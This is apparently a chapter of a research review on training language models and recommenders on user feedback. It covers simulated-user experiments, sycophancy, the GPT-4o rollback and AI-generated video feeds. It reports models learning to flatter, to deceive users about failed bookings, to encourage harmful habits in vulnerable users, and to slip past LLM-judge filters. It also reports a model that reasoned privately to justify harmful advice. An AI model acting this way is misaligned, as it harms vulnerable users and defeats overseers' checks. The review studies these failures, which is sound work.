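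ByteDance's second reward model agreed with human judges on 69.5% of new pairs of videos but picked the one with more clicks only 53.3% of the time, which gives some idea of how far clicks differ from quality. Bu and colleagues suggest that most of the videos were already good enough that other factors decided which one people clicked on. Training on clicks alone didn't make the videos worse by this measure, since they beat the untrained system's videos 51.7% of the time. Training on quality alone raised that figure to 60.2%. But advertising experts wrote the quality standards, which include how well a video grabs attention, so even a high score is little evidence that a video serves the viewer's interests.

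A higher conversion rate is better evidence that an advertisement reached someone who wanted the product, but it also counts purchases that buyers later regret. Refunds, complaints or a survey some weeks later could help identify those purchases, but the reported results from Meta, TikTok and Kuaishou include none of these measures.

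## What language models learn when users' reactions are the reward

Chai, Meta and Kuaishou mainly reported whether training on users' reactions increased conversation length, clicks or revenue. To find out what else the training changes, researchers have run controlled experiments, mostly with language models simulating the users. Simulation lets the researchers choose what each user rewards, and it avoids harming real people if the chatbot starts giving dangerous advice.

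### Training on a thumbs-up

Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception When Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open chatbot model from Meta, to please simulated users. The model had already gone through safety training. They used Kahneman–Tversky Optimization (KTO), which suits a thumbs-up button because it works with single outputs labelled good or bad, whereas DPO needs pairs. In simplified form, KTO reduces these losses:

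good output: loss = 1 − σ( β × (log[new/old] − z) )

bad output: loss = 1 − σ( β × (z − log[new/old]) )

As in the DPO formula, "new" and "old" are the output's probabilities under the current and earlier models, and σ and β have the same roles. The added term z estimates how far the model as a whole has moved from the earlier version. With β = 1 and z = 0, doubling the probability of a good output or halving that of a bad one cuts that output's loss from 0.5 to 0.33.

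Each training round had four steps:

1. The current model held thousands of short conversations with simulated users.
2. Another language model, playing the user, rated the replies from 1 to 10.
3. The top sixteenth of the conversations got a thumbs-up and the bottom sixteenth a thumbs-down, so 160 conversations gave ten of each.
4. KTO updated the model on these labels, and the next round began with the updated model.

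Williams and colleagues did this in four settings.

| Setting | What simulated users tended to reward | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | Support for a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | Not hearing that the booking tool had failed | Claim success, or talk the user out of booking |
| Advice | Replies after they had tried something risky and enjoyed it | Leave out the risks |
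| Politics | Agreement with their views | Agree, even with extreme views |

The harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training and then grew more extreme. It also appeared in Google's Gemma-2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters. Its appearance is surprising because the original Llama model almost never behaved this way, except sometimes in the advice setting, and the method finds new behaviour only by random sampling. Slightly more indulgent replies apparently earned slightly higher ratings, so training could reach the extreme ones in steps.

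The conversations lasted only one or two exchanges. Williams and colleagues tried training on up to ten, but the training became unstable and produced no significant increase in harm. We can therefore learn little from the experiment about whether a chatbot would learn to change a user gradually to earn more reward later.

### Singling out vulnerable users

Realistically, not everyone with a gambling problem wants a chatbot to encourage it, so in another version of the therapy setting, only some users rewarded encouragement. These vulnerable users had profiles suggesting that they were gullible or too dependent on the chatbot, while the other profiles described independent people. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage their harmful habits and kept giving everyone else appropriate advice. The vulnerable users received harmful replies about as often as when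 they made up a larger share.

A profile that calls a user gullible makes vulnerable users easy to identify, so Williams and colleagues tested less obvious clues. Half the users were vulnerable. In one test, the profiles differed only in the user's favourite colour, which was red for vulnerable users and blue for the rest. The model learned the harmful behaviour faster than it had with the "gullible" profiles, perhaps because that word had made it more cautious. Another test had no profiles, only subtle differences in the users' opening messages. The model had difficulty telling the users apart after one message but did so easily after two.

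When the opening messages were identical, the model had to identify vulnerable users from the rest of the conversation. It often made mistakes. About 75% of its conversations with vulnerable users were harmful, but so were 20% of its conversations with other users.

### When the model cannot tell users apart

*Lowering the Bar for Everyone* (Zhang, Xie et al., 2026) examined this spillover using RLVER, an existing system for training empathetic chatbots. Each simulated user in RLVER has a private goal, and the reward is how good the user feels at the end of the conversation. In the standard pool, 24.6% of users privately want to hear that they did nothing wrong. Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model from Alibaba, on pools in which this share ranged from 0% to 50%. The model held four conversations with the same user, and the training method, GRPO, reinforced those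 that scored above the group's average.

The researchers tested the models on 1,000 posts from a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and ask whether they were in the wrong. Reddit users had found half of the posters at fault. The researchers counted a reply as an endorsement if it said the poster wasn't in the wrong and didn't mention any fault of theirs.

Before training, the model endorsed 34% of the posters at fault and 61% of the others. Training without validation-seekers left the first figure at 34% to 36%. Every additional ten percentage points of validation-seekers raised it by three to four points. The model also endorsed more of the posters who weren't at fault, so it had not lost the ability to distinguish them. Zhang and colleagues separated the two effects with measures from signal detection theory:

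discrimination = z(others endorsed) − z(at-fault endorsed)

criterion = −½ × [z(others endorsed) + z(at-fault endorsed)]

The function z converts a percentage into a position on a bell curve: 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes about 1. The original model's discrimination was 0.28 + 0.41 = 0.69, and its criterion was 0.07. Raising the share of validation-seekers from zero to 50% lowered the criterion by about 0.46 and raised discrimination by 0.12. With those changes, the model would endorse roughly 50% of the posters at fault and 79% of the others.

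Asking for honesty barely helped. In the runs with at least the standard share of validation-seekers, endorsement of posters at fault rose by an average of 13 points when the posters made no request and 11 points when they asked the model to tell them directly if they were in the wrong.

The results changed when the model could see each user's goal during training. It then endorsed at least 96% of validation-seekers, whether or not they were at fault, and was stricter than the original model with other posters who were at fault. This partly replicates the targeting result with a different model, training method and reward. But an arbitrary tag marking the validation-seekers did not lead to targeting, although favourite colours had done so for Williams and colleagues. Zhang and colleagues tried the tag in only one run, which had settled into an unusual way of earning reward, so this is weak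 evidence against the earlier finding.

Zhang and colleagues also checked six usable chatbot models that other teams had trained for empathy and released. When posters who were at fault asked for honesty, five of the six models endorsed them more often than their base models did. Before looking, Zhang and colleagues had predicted this effect in two particular models, and the prediction held for only one.

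### Competing for customers, voters and readers

A company may reward a message for beating a rival's, whether or not anyone likes it. In *Moloch's Bargain*, El and Zou (2025) trained Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct to write messages that win this kind of competition. The models wrote sales pitches for electronics on Amazon, campaign statements for real American candidates, and social media posts about news articles. For each product, candidate or article, the model wrote two messages. GPT-4o-mini then simulated twenty people with different biographies, who each explained their thoughts and picked a favourite.

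El and Zou compared two training methods. Rejection fine-tuning trains the model to imitate the message that most of the audience preferred, along with the reasoning the model wrote before it. Text feedback also trains the model to predict what each audience member thought of the messages:

loss = −log P(winning message) − λ × sum of log P(each person's thoughts)

The number λ sets how much the predictions matter and was 1 in these experiments. The idea is that an explanation carries more information than a vote. If a customer says the second sentence was convincing but the ending was too pushy, the model can learn which part to keep.

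The table shows the results for text feedback, which usually won more contests. GPT-4o checked each message against the original product description, biography or article.

| Arena and problem | Model | Contests won against untrained model | Problem rate before | Problem rate after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales: misrepresentation | Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales: misrepresentation | Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
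| Elections: disinformation | Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections: disinformation | Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media: disinformation | Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media: disinformation | Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the trained model described a watch case as silicone when the product description didn't mention silicone. In another, it gave the death toll of a bombing as 80 instead of 78. El and Zou had told the models to stay truthful, but the simulated audience saw only the messages, so it couldn't penalize invented details. The share of campaign statements with populist rhetoric also rose, from 27% to 30% for Qwen and from 23% to 25% for Llama.

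Some of these changes are too small to mean much. When GPT-4o checked the untrained Llama model's sales pitches three times, the misrepresentation rate ranged from 1.8% to 2.5%, a spread larger than the increase after training. The abstract pairs a 6.3% gain in sales with a 14.0% rise in deceptive marketing, but the two figures come from different training methods. The method that produced the 6.3% gain increased misrepresentation by only 5.7%, from 2.28% to 2.41% of pitches.

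The trade-off was clearest in Qwen's social media posts, which contained nearly three times as much disinformation as before. Llama's posts became more accurate and won more contests, so the trade-off is not inevitable. The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou replaced the biographies with facts such as age, income and education, misrepresentation and populism still rose on average, but election disinformation did not change on average and encouragement of harmful behaviour on social media fell slightly.

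### Tests and filters that missed the harm

Standard safety tests can miss these problems. Williams and colleagues ran two tests of sycophancy and one of toxic language, and the harmful models often scored about the same as the original. One sycophancy test checks whether a model changes its answer to a quiz question when the user suggests a different one, and the other checks whether it praises work more when the user claims to like it or to have written it. When only 2% of users had been vulnerable, the scores did not differ at all, which makes sense because quiz questions contain no sign of a vulnerable user.

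Mixing ordinary safety examples into the training data improved the safety test scores but did little to reduce harm in the therapy setting, even when the examples made up as much as 75% of the data. A company could therefore see better safety results for a chatbot that still encouraged people to gamble.

The test could include the signs of vulnerability, as a reader suggested under the researchers' online post, also called *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. One of the researchers replied that this would probably reveal much more sycophancy and toxicity. But testers would need to know which signs to include, and the experiment with favourite colours shows that these can be arbitrary.

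Zhang and colleagues also found that common sycophancy and empathy tests missed the increase in endorsements. One test counts a warm reply as validating even when it points out the user's fault, so it can't distinguish kindness from undeserved agreement. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) measures manipulation more directly, using experiments on people in the US, the UK and India to record how often a model uses manipulative tactics and whether people's beliefs and behaviour change. Such tests are a clear improvement, but an average over many participants could still hide harm to 2% of them.

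Williams and colleagues also tried to remove harmful conversations before training, using GPT-4o-mini as a judge. This often helped but didn't solve the problem. In the therapy setting, the judge eventually rejected nearly every conversation, but the model still learned to encourage harmful habits by training on the few borderline replies that passed. The more indulgent of these replies earned higher ratings, so training made the model more indulgent, to the point of producing replies the judge would have rejected. Removing every clearly harmful example may therefore not be enough if the slightly worse of the remaining examples still earn higher ratings.

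In the booking setting, the judge caught false claims of success, so the model learned to talk users out of booking instead, for example by questioning whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather. The judge often missed this, even though the researchers had told it that users couldn't see the tool's errors and that hiding them was deceptive.

More recent judges also have trouble detecting subtle manipulation. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) asked language models to identify replies that used a customer's disclosed situation, such as anxiety or lack of money, to push an option. Without special training, the judges averaged at most 62% accuracy on a test where guessing would score 50%. Detectors trained for the task reached 79%, but were less accurate on kinds of vulnerability missing from their training data.

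The study gave 15 models a hidden sales goal in their instructions, so it did not test what models learn from feedback. It does show that many models can already exploit a customer's vulnerability if asked to sell something. Fourteen of the 15 pushed the hidden goal, and 12 used customers' distress or financial strain to do so. The exception, OpenAI's GPT-6.1-sol, pushed it in at most 2.1% of replies. Results from small models released in 2024 may therefore reveal little about how easily feedback would corrupt the best current ones.

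Reading a model's reasoning isn't a reliable safeguard either. When Williams and colleagues let their trained models think privately before replying, the models almost always justified harmful advice as good for the user. In one case, the prompt said that thousands of doctors were certain a drug would kill the person, and the model concluded that the doctors were wrong.

### Are simulated users too easy to please?

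The main objection to these experiments is that simulated users may reward things that real people would not. Williams and colleagues concede that some of their settings are unrealistic, because the booking tool always fails and harmful choices lead to good experiences. A real person might also hear from a spouse that the chatbot's advice was terrible, or arrive at the hotel and learn that no reservation was made.

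*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated customers were wordier and more uniformly polite than real ones. When GPT-4o played the customer, 1% of its messages were short, compared with 29% of people's messages. The simulated customers also provided more information and complained less harshly, which made the task easier for chatbots.

Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026), in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*, tested whether what a chatbot learns from simulated users carries over to people. They trained copies of a small model against different simulators and had 283 people compare the results. The copy trained against a language model playing a user scored higher with that simulator, but people preferred it to the untrained model only 51% of the time. The copy trained against a simulator built from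 real users' messages won 58% of comparisons. Language models provided the rewards by judging the quality of the conversation, so the study doesn't show whether manipulation would carry over. It suggests that a chatbot can learn to score much higher with simulated users without people liking it more, and that better simulators would reduce this gap for both helpful and harmful behaviour.

El and Zou found that the gains carried over to real people. When participants compared sales pitches from the trained and untrained Llama models, they chose the trained model's pitch in 520 of 925 cases (56.2%), almost exactly the rate among simulated customers. But participants only said which description would make them more likely to buy. They could not examine the product and discover that the silicone claim was made up, so the test shows that the trained model's pitches were more persuasive but doesn't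 show whether people would keep rewarding false ones.

Williams and colleagues reply that their result doesn't require most users to be like the simulated ones, because a model can learn to identify a small minority who reward harmful replies. They argue that the number of such users probably matters more than their share, just as a language model can learn about Paris even if Paris makes up less than 5% of its training data. If a service collected a million ratings a day and one in a thousand rewarded a harmful reply, the model would have 1,000 such examples daily.

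This reply is persuasive when the chatbot can recognize the minority, for instance from a stored profile or a few revealing messages, but much weaker when it can't. In Zhang and colleagues' experiment, the harm to other users grew by three to four points for every ten-point increase in the share of validation-seekers. If the same relationship holds for small shares, a pool with 2% validation-seekers would raise undeserved endorsements by less than one point. So a small minority could lead a chatbot to treat that minority very badly, but would probably not make it much more flattering to everyone.

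A minority of users can also deliberately change how a model behaves for everyone. *LLM Hypnosis (2025)* shows that a small amount of malicious feedback from ordinary users can teach a model false information that it then repeats to others.

Some weaknesses don't depend on a minority of users. Even a sensible user may give a thumbs-up to a false booking confirmation because the error is hidden. Williams and colleagues also cite an experiment by Wen and colleagues in which training on feedback from human evaluators led models to mislead people about factual and coding questions. Those evaluators were anonymous to the model, while a chatbot that learns from its users can adapt to each of them.

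Real feedback also has faults that a model could learn to exploit. *CharacterFlywheel (2026)*, an account of chatbots in commercial use, reports that users often give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, when flattery and friendly goodbyes are common. A reward model trained on these ratings can therefore learn to favour flattery, the problem that led OpenAI to withdraw an update to GPT-4o in 2025. Users also tended not to reward clarifying questions, which taught the reward model to prefer long answers. After a failed experiment, the developers stopped using models of user signals as a direct reward in reinforcement learning. They still use these models' scores, along with others, to choose among candidate replies, which optimizes less strongly for user signals but doesn't remove the bias.

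Simulated users are also becoming part of ordinary training. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026) describes reinforcement learning with simulated users as a distinct training approach for tasks from travel planning to persuasion. *World Model-Guided Reinforcement Learning via Counterfactual User Engagement Simulation* trains a small recommender on predicted reactions to 48,000 unlabelled examples. Companies that train this way could discover manipulative strategies before any real user has rewarded them, but would learn only after release whether those strategies work on people.

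## Feeds of generated video and feeds steered by language models

In autumn 2025, Meta and OpenAI each launched a feed made up entirely of AI-generated video. These feeds show what happens when a platform lets anyone make a video by describing it. They provide little evidence about the effects of training a video generator on viewers' reactions, because neither company has described doing so.

### Who makes the clips and who picks them

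Meta launched its Vibes feed inside the Meta AI app in September 2025. eWeek's *Meta Tests Standalone ‘Vibes’ App to Compete With OpenAI’s Sora* (2026) describes a stream of AI-created clips that users can scroll through, remix and share. Users make a clip by writing a prompt or altering an existing clip, and can then add music or change the visual style. According to ContentGrip's *Meta spins off Vibes as a standalone app for AI-generated videos*, users can also post their clips to Instagram and Facebook, where they appear among ordinary videos. OpenAI's Sora app worked similarly and let people put their own likeness into clips.

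In both apps, a user decides what to make, a video generator makes it, and a separate ranking system determines who sees it. The generator is an AI creator, but the feed still ranks a closed catalogue of existing videos.

Meta has since applied this arrangement to small games. In its Pocket app, users describe a game and AI writes the code (Gangwar, 2026, *Meta's new app is basically social media for vibe-coded games and experiences*). The games react to touch, can use the phone's camera and photos, and appear in a social feed for others to try. Pocket was available across the US by August 2026 (Constantin, 2026, *Meta's Pocket app is now live across the US*).

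### How OpenAI ranked the Sora feed

OpenAI published the ranking principles for its Sora feed in *The Sora feed philosophy* (2026). The system could use a user's posts, follows, likes, comments and remixes, their approximate location, and their ChatGPT history unless they turned that off. For each video, it could consider views, likes, comments, remixes and requests to see less of the same, along with the author's followers and past results. It used these signals to predict whether the user would like to see the video and "riff off of" it.

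Most of these signals could be used in any feed, but OpenAI's stated plans for them were less usual. It intended to favour creativity and active participation over passive scrolling, and videos from people the user was connected to over those from strangers. Users could tell the algorithm in words what they were in the mood for. Parents could turn off personalization for their teenagers and control continuous scrolling. OpenAI also excluded low-quality videos made mainly as engagement bait.

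A feed that favours remixes still rewards engagement, but of a different kind. Remixing takes more effort than viewing, so a misleading opening shot probably won't get many remixes. A platform could still optimize for remixes too hard, since a joke template that anyone can copy will attract more of them than a finished short film. OpenAI's document gives no weights, so outsiders can't tell how much the preference for creativity affected the feed.

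### Sora's closure and Vibes's uncertain popularity

Sora passed a million downloads, reportedly faster than ChatGPT had. By January 2026 it had fallen out of the top 100 iPhone apps in the US, according to Neowin's *OpenAI to shut down Sora app and APIs* (2026). EcomCrew's *OpenAI Shuts Down Sora Six Months After Its Viral Launch* (2026), from a trade site for online sellers, puts monthly downloads at about 3.3 million in November 2025 and 1.1 million in February 2026. The article estimates that users spent only about $2.1 million in the app over its lifetime.

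OpenAI announced in March 2026 that it would discontinue Sora. Axios' *OpenAI to discontinue Sora video app* (2026) reports that the company wanted to narrow its focus and that Sora was using a lot of scarce computing power. AP's *OpenAI pulls the plug on Sora* (2026) notes that the app had also raised alarm in Hollywood and elsewhere, partly over deepfakes. The website and app closed on 26 April, and OpenAI set 24 September as the closing date for the service that other companies' software used, according to *OpenAI Exits Video Generation*.

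Downloads count new users, so a fall in downloads doesn't show whether existing users had tired of generated video. YouTube and TikTok receive videos that someone else has paid to make, but OpenAI had to pay for the computing behind every clip, so its feed could fail financially even if viewers enjoyed it.

Meta has been more positive about Vibes but has published little evidence. In the *Earnings Call Transcript* (2025) for the third quarter of 2025, chief executive Mark Zuckerberg said that retention was "looking good so far" and that usage was growing quickly each week, but he gave no retention figure. The finance chief said that image and video creation in the Meta AI app had grown more than tenfold since the launch. She also mentioned 20 billion images, but that number covered all of Meta's products.

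Meta later reported that content generation in the app had tripled over the year to the fourth quarter of 2025. Social Media Today's *Do you want to scroll through an endless feed* (2026) calls this a little misleading, because the app had offered no simple way to make such videos a year earlier. These figures also count only what people made, so they don't measure how much anyone watched.

In February 2026, Meta was testing Vibes as a separate app in countries including Mexico and Brazil, according to *Meta Vibes* (Kata, 2026). In his opening statement in Meta's results for the third quarter of 2026 (Meta, 2026), Zuckerberg named the company's Muse models as milestones but didn't mention Vibes. This omission is at most weak evidence that Vibes had become less important to the company.

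### Did Zuckerberg announce a third era?

In his opening remarks on the October 2025 call, Zuckerberg said that social media had gone through "two eras so far", first posts from friends and family and then posts from creators. He said AI would add "yet another huge corpus of content on top of those". Some news summaries, such as Particle.news' *Meta Pivots Facebook and Instagram Feeds to AI-Generated Content*, reported that he had described AI-made content as social media's third era, which is a fair inference but not a phrase he used.

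He expected better recommendation systems to become more valuable as the volume of AI content grew, so his plan was for a larger catalogue and a better system for ranking it. On an earlier call quoted by 404 Media, he also included content that AI summarizes or compiles from existing material, which is closer to editing than creating.

On Meta's January 2026 earnings call, Mark Zuckerberg predicted that users would soon open its apps to find an AI that understands them and can "even generate great personalized content for you". The system would then choose what to make, instead of another user.

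### Making content without a request

| System | What starts a new item | Who receives it |
|---|---|---|
| Vibes and Sora | A user's prompt or remix | Viewers chosen by the ranking system |
| Pocket | A user's description of a game | The user and people browsing the feed |
| Kuaishou's advertising videos | A prediction of users' interests | Users whose predicted interests match |
| ChatGPT Pulse | A scheduled look at one user's past chats | That user |
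| Zuckerberg's proposal | An AI's understanding of one user | That user |

No large platform appears to have taken this step in an entertainment feed. Kuaishou's system, described by Cheng and colleagues, comes close for video, but it can show several users the same advertisement. OpenAI's ChatGPT Pulse comes closer in text, preparing personal briefings without a prompt for each one, although the user has agreed to receive them.

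Cost is one likely reason that video lags behind. Suppose a clip costs 10 cents to generate. If 10,000 people watch it, the cost per view is a thousandth of a cent. If the company instead makes each clip for one person, and that person watches 200 in an evening, it spends $20, far more than it could earn from showing that person ads. Generating text costs much less, so a company could afford to tailor captions or headlines to each viewer long before it could do the same with video.

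### What a language model reads when it ranks

Language models can also change how a feed ranks ordinary posts. X describes its ranker as based on Grok, xAI's language model. The ranking code that X published in January 2026 uses a neural network design adapted from Grok, but the network takes in a history of the user's likes, replies and other actions, with posts and authors represented by learned lists of numbers, rather than reading each post as a chatbot would. It predicts the chances of more than a dozen actions, from liking a post to blocking its author, and the system combines them in a weighted sum, so the ranking still targets engagement.

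Elon Musk, who owns X, has said that Grok would read every post and that users could adjust their feeds by asking it. Reading the posts would give the ranker information about their content, but it wouldn't by itself change the objective the ranker maximizes.

Meta's plans for 2026 included using language models to label the topics of videos and posts more precisely. Fortune (2026) reports that the company was also working on merging language models with its recommendation systems. Zuckerberg said the combined system would understand people's "unique personal goals" and show them content that helps them improve their lives in the ways they want. But the results he gave investors in October 2025 were about time spent, which better recommendations had increased by 5% on Facebook and 10% on Threads, Meta's text-based network. A system that knows someone's goals could use them to help that person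 or to find more absorbing videos, and time spent can rise in both cases.

Meta also lets users adjust their feeds with written requests. Since December 2025, Instagram has shown some users the topics it predicts they like in Reels, its short-video feed, and let them type in others. On Threads, users can write a public post beginning "Dear Algo" that asks for more or less of something, and the request affects their feed for three days.

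The effect of a written request depends on how the ranking system uses it. Suppose someone asks for more gardening, and the system adds 0.3 to the engagement score of every gardening post. Those posts move up the feed but stay in the same order relative to each other, so an argument about weedkiller can still appear above a guide to pruning. A request for "gardening, but no arguments" could change that order if a language model reads the posts and scores how well each one fits the request. The user would then be correcting a fault in the engagement score that choosing topics can't fix.

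### Why people might want these feeds

Vibes and Pocket let people who can't film, animate or write code try out a good idea for a video or game in minutes, and remixing lets others build on it. Viewers may benefit too. Stratechery's *Sora, AI Bicycles, and Meta Disruption* calls Vibes "genuinely compelling" but says its writer soon tired of his Sora feed. It explains the difference with a rule of thumb that 90% of users consume, 9% edit or distribute, and 1% create, and argues that Sora suited the 9% and Vibes the 90%. If this is right, OpenAI's preference for active participation may have made Sora less appealing to most of its potential audience.

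A platform that generates its own videos also has a safety advantage. An ordinary platform has to find harmful videos after someone uploads them, while OpenAI could refuse to generate them and then scan the videos it did generate. Viewers of an all-AI feed also know that nothing in it is footage of a real event, but a clip loses that context when someone posts it elsewhere.

### The effects of cheap supply

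AI generation changes which videos are profitable to make. Suppose a platform pays $1 per thousand views. A video that costs $50 to film breaks even at 50,000 views, while one that costs 10 cents to generate breaks even at 100. If the platform shows every new video to 100 people to test it, even one that gets no further views earns back its cost. Someone could then profit by uploading thousands of clips without caring whether any of them is good.

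A better ranker only partly solves this problem, because it has to show a clip to someone before it can learn from their reactions. Each test takes up viewers' attention, and the number of tests grows with the number of uploads. The platform could limit uploads, judge quality before the first showing, or stop paying for cheap clips. OpenAI's exclusion of engagement bait was a rule of this kind, though a person or system still had to recognize the bait.

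Human creators could lose viewers even if their videos are as good as before. Zuckerberg spoke of adding AI content "on top of" existing posts. This can expand the catalogue, but unless people spend more time watching, each minute of generated video replaces a minute of something else. The figures Meta and OpenAI have published don't measure how much viewing their feeds took from human creators.

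Creators' own work can also be used to generate new content. In July 2026, Meta withdrew a tool that let Instagram users generate images by tagging public accounts. The company said the feature had "missed the mark" (Miller, 2026, *Meta shuts down AI tool after backlash over public Instagram accounts*).

Generated feeds may also become repetitive because many users rely on the same generator, which fills in whatever their prompts leave out. According to Pulse Nigeria's *Meta Gives Its AI‑Generated Video Feature “Vibes” an App of Its Own*, Vibes can suggest popular styles, music and effects to fit a clip to current trends. If users accept those suggestions and the feed promotes the results, the styles become even more popular. But cheap generation also makes it worthwhile to cover subjects that nobody would pay to film, so a feed could offer more subjects even as its videos look increasingly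 alike.

### Sanitization and other harms inside the ranking system

Platforms can also use generative models for tasks that users never see, such as describing images or expanding searches. In *Algorithmic Harms Associated with Generative Model-Augmented Recommendation Systems*, Herlihy, Xi and colleagues (2026) classify the ways this can go wrong in recommenders that don't hold conversations. They all work at Pinterest, a platform where people search for and save images.

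| Harm | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Derogatory or stereotyped portrayal | The output demeans a group | A search for "food for tall women" leads to advice on maintaining a healthy weight |
| Erasure or wrong inference | The system replaces or guesses a personal attribute | A search for "bi pride" outfits returns gay pride shirts |
| Poor quality of service | The system ignores an attribute that the user supplied | "Outfits for women 50+" becomes a search for comfortable, stylish footwear |
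| Sanitization | The output describes harmful material in positive terms | A picture of used syringes gets an uplifting caption |
| Hallucination | The output makes unsupported claims | A description invents a product's suitability for a vulnerable group |
| Superfluous or insincere social messages | The output stresses an attribute that is beside the point | A caption calls one group of women "diverse" but not another |

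Sanitization is the least familiar of these. Herlihy and colleagues gave GPT-4o a photograph of rubbish that included used syringes. When asked only for a caption, the model mentioned the syringes. When the prompt also requested a positive, uplifting tone where possible, its caption left out the syringes and included a call to "join the movement for a cleaner, healthier planet". The model similarly captioned a photograph of cars under floodwater with a message about community spirit.

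A caption like this can do more damage than an obviously offensive one. Software that uses the caption to classify the image may recommend it to people looking for environmental projects, and a safety filter that checks only the caption will not flag it. The instruction that caused the problem may even have been a safety measure. Herlihy and colleagues also warn that objectives such as engagement or revenue can conflict with the material a model has to describe.

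These examples show that the failures can happen, but the paper doesn't measure how often they do or whether they have affected Pinterest's users. GPT-4o is also an older model, and newer ones may handle the same instructions better.

Herlihy and colleagues recommend screening out unsuitable inputs, letting the model decline a task that makes no sense for an image, and keeping an older, non-generative system as a fallback. Adding more prohibitions to the prompt can backfire. The search for women over 50 lost its meaning because the prompt had forbidden any mention of age or sex. Safety checks also need to compare the output with the input, since the caption about a cleaner planet looks harmful only when it is checked together with the syringes in the input.

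## Sycophancy in general-purpose assistants

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with, flatter or validate the user at the expense of accuracy or the user's interests. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) gives the example of a chatbot that will probably say yes if you ask whether films are getting longer, and also if you ask whether they are getting shorter.

Researchers use the word "sycophancy" for several different measurements. *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (Batzner, Stocker and colleagues, 2025) identifies five approaches, such as giving the user a persona with opinions or asking "Are you sure?" after a correct answer. None of the studies it reviewed checked whether people perceived the replies as sycophantic. Tests of factual agreement can also miss validation, since a chatbot can flatter users while contradicting them, for example by replying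 "You did what's right for you" to someone who writes "I think I did something wrong".

People often conflate three causes of sycophancy. Developers may train a model on approval signals, which leads it to produce more replies that users like. They may choose which version to release based on engagement figures, even if they never train on those figures. Or the model may have learned to agree too readily from the text and example conversations it imitated earlier in training. Removing thumbs-up data from the reward would address only the first cause.

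### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined changes that had each looked beneficial alone, including changes to memory, fresher data, and an added reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that user feedback probably amplified the shift toward sycophancy.

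A made-up example shows how this can happen. Suppose an honest reply scores 1.0 on the main signal and 0.5 on predicted thumbs, while a flattering reply scores 0.8 and 1.0. If the main signal has 90% of the weight, the honest reply scores higher overall, 0.95 to 0.82. At 60%, the flattering reply scores higher, 0.88 to 0.80, even though the replies' scores on each signal are the same.

OpenAI then compared several candidate versions in A/B tests. The winner was a version called HH, according to *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality* (Hill and Valentino-DeVries, 2025), a New York Times investigation based on interviews with more than 40 current and former employees. Four employees said that users preferred HH's replies and were more likely to return to it daily. OpenAI confirms that the test users seemed to like the new model. It says its A/B tests measure usage patterns,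 among other things, but doesn't mention a rise in daily returns.

The two accounts differ more on what testers noticed. OpenAI says some expert testers felt the model was "slightly off", but nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that Model Behavior, the team responsible for ChatGPT's tone, found HH too eager to prolong conversations and validate users. Three employees said the team had created a Slack channel to discuss the sycophancy. Both accounts could be true if these concerns never reached the formal test results.

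OpenAI had no sycophancy test among its release checks, and its other tests generally looked good. It admits that it gave users' positive reactions more weight than testers' doubts when it released the model, a decision it now calls "the wrong call".

The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. Users quickly complained about the flattery. When one jokingly asked about opening a "soggy cereal cafe", ChatGPT replied that the idea "has potential". Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt, the instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday it began restoring an earlier version of the model, which took about a day.

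Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that the restored version, which OpenAI described as more balanced, was GG, an update from late March. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had just written that "the last couple of" updates were too sycophantic, and according to the reporters these included GG. They say OpenAI kept it because it did not want to lose improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback therefore removed the worst version, but hundreds of millions of people were left with another that Altman had criticized.

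Approval training and release decisions both contributed to the episode. The thumbs data helped shape HH, and the A/B results helped persuade OpenAI to release it despite testers' objections. OpenAI doesn't say in either account how sycophantic the model would have been without the added reward, so the accounts don't show how much each change mattered.

OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before each release, give hands-on testing more weight, and block releases over behaviour problems even when A/B tests look good. In its shorter first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. That weighting could discourage praise that users soon tire of, though long-term metrics can also reward slower kinds of influence, as they can in feeds.

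### Usage targets after the rollback

In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o as the default model with GPT-5, which was less validating and pushed back against delusional thinking. Some users found GPT-5 cold and said they felt they had lost a friend.

Four employees told Hill and Valentino-DeVries that Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, declared a "Code Orange" in October. They said he told staff that OpenAI faced its greatest competitive pressure yet and that the safer chatbot wasn't connecting with users. A linked memo set a goal of increasing daily active users by 5% by the end of the year. A spokesperson told the reporters that OpenAI wants to help users reach their goals, and pays attention to whether they return because this shows that ChatGPT is useful.

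In December, news outlets reported a "code red" memo in which Altman told staff to focus on improving ChatGPT. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT in February 2026.

A target for daily users gives managers a reason to release whichever version of a product brings people back most often, which is the kind of selection Krueger and colleagues simulated. However, the target is not a training reward, and a company can meet it by making the product faster or more accurate.

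### How preference training could amplify agreement

Many researchers blame sycophancy on preference training, which uses comparisons between better and worse replies. If the people making the comparisons favour agreement, the model learns to agree more often.

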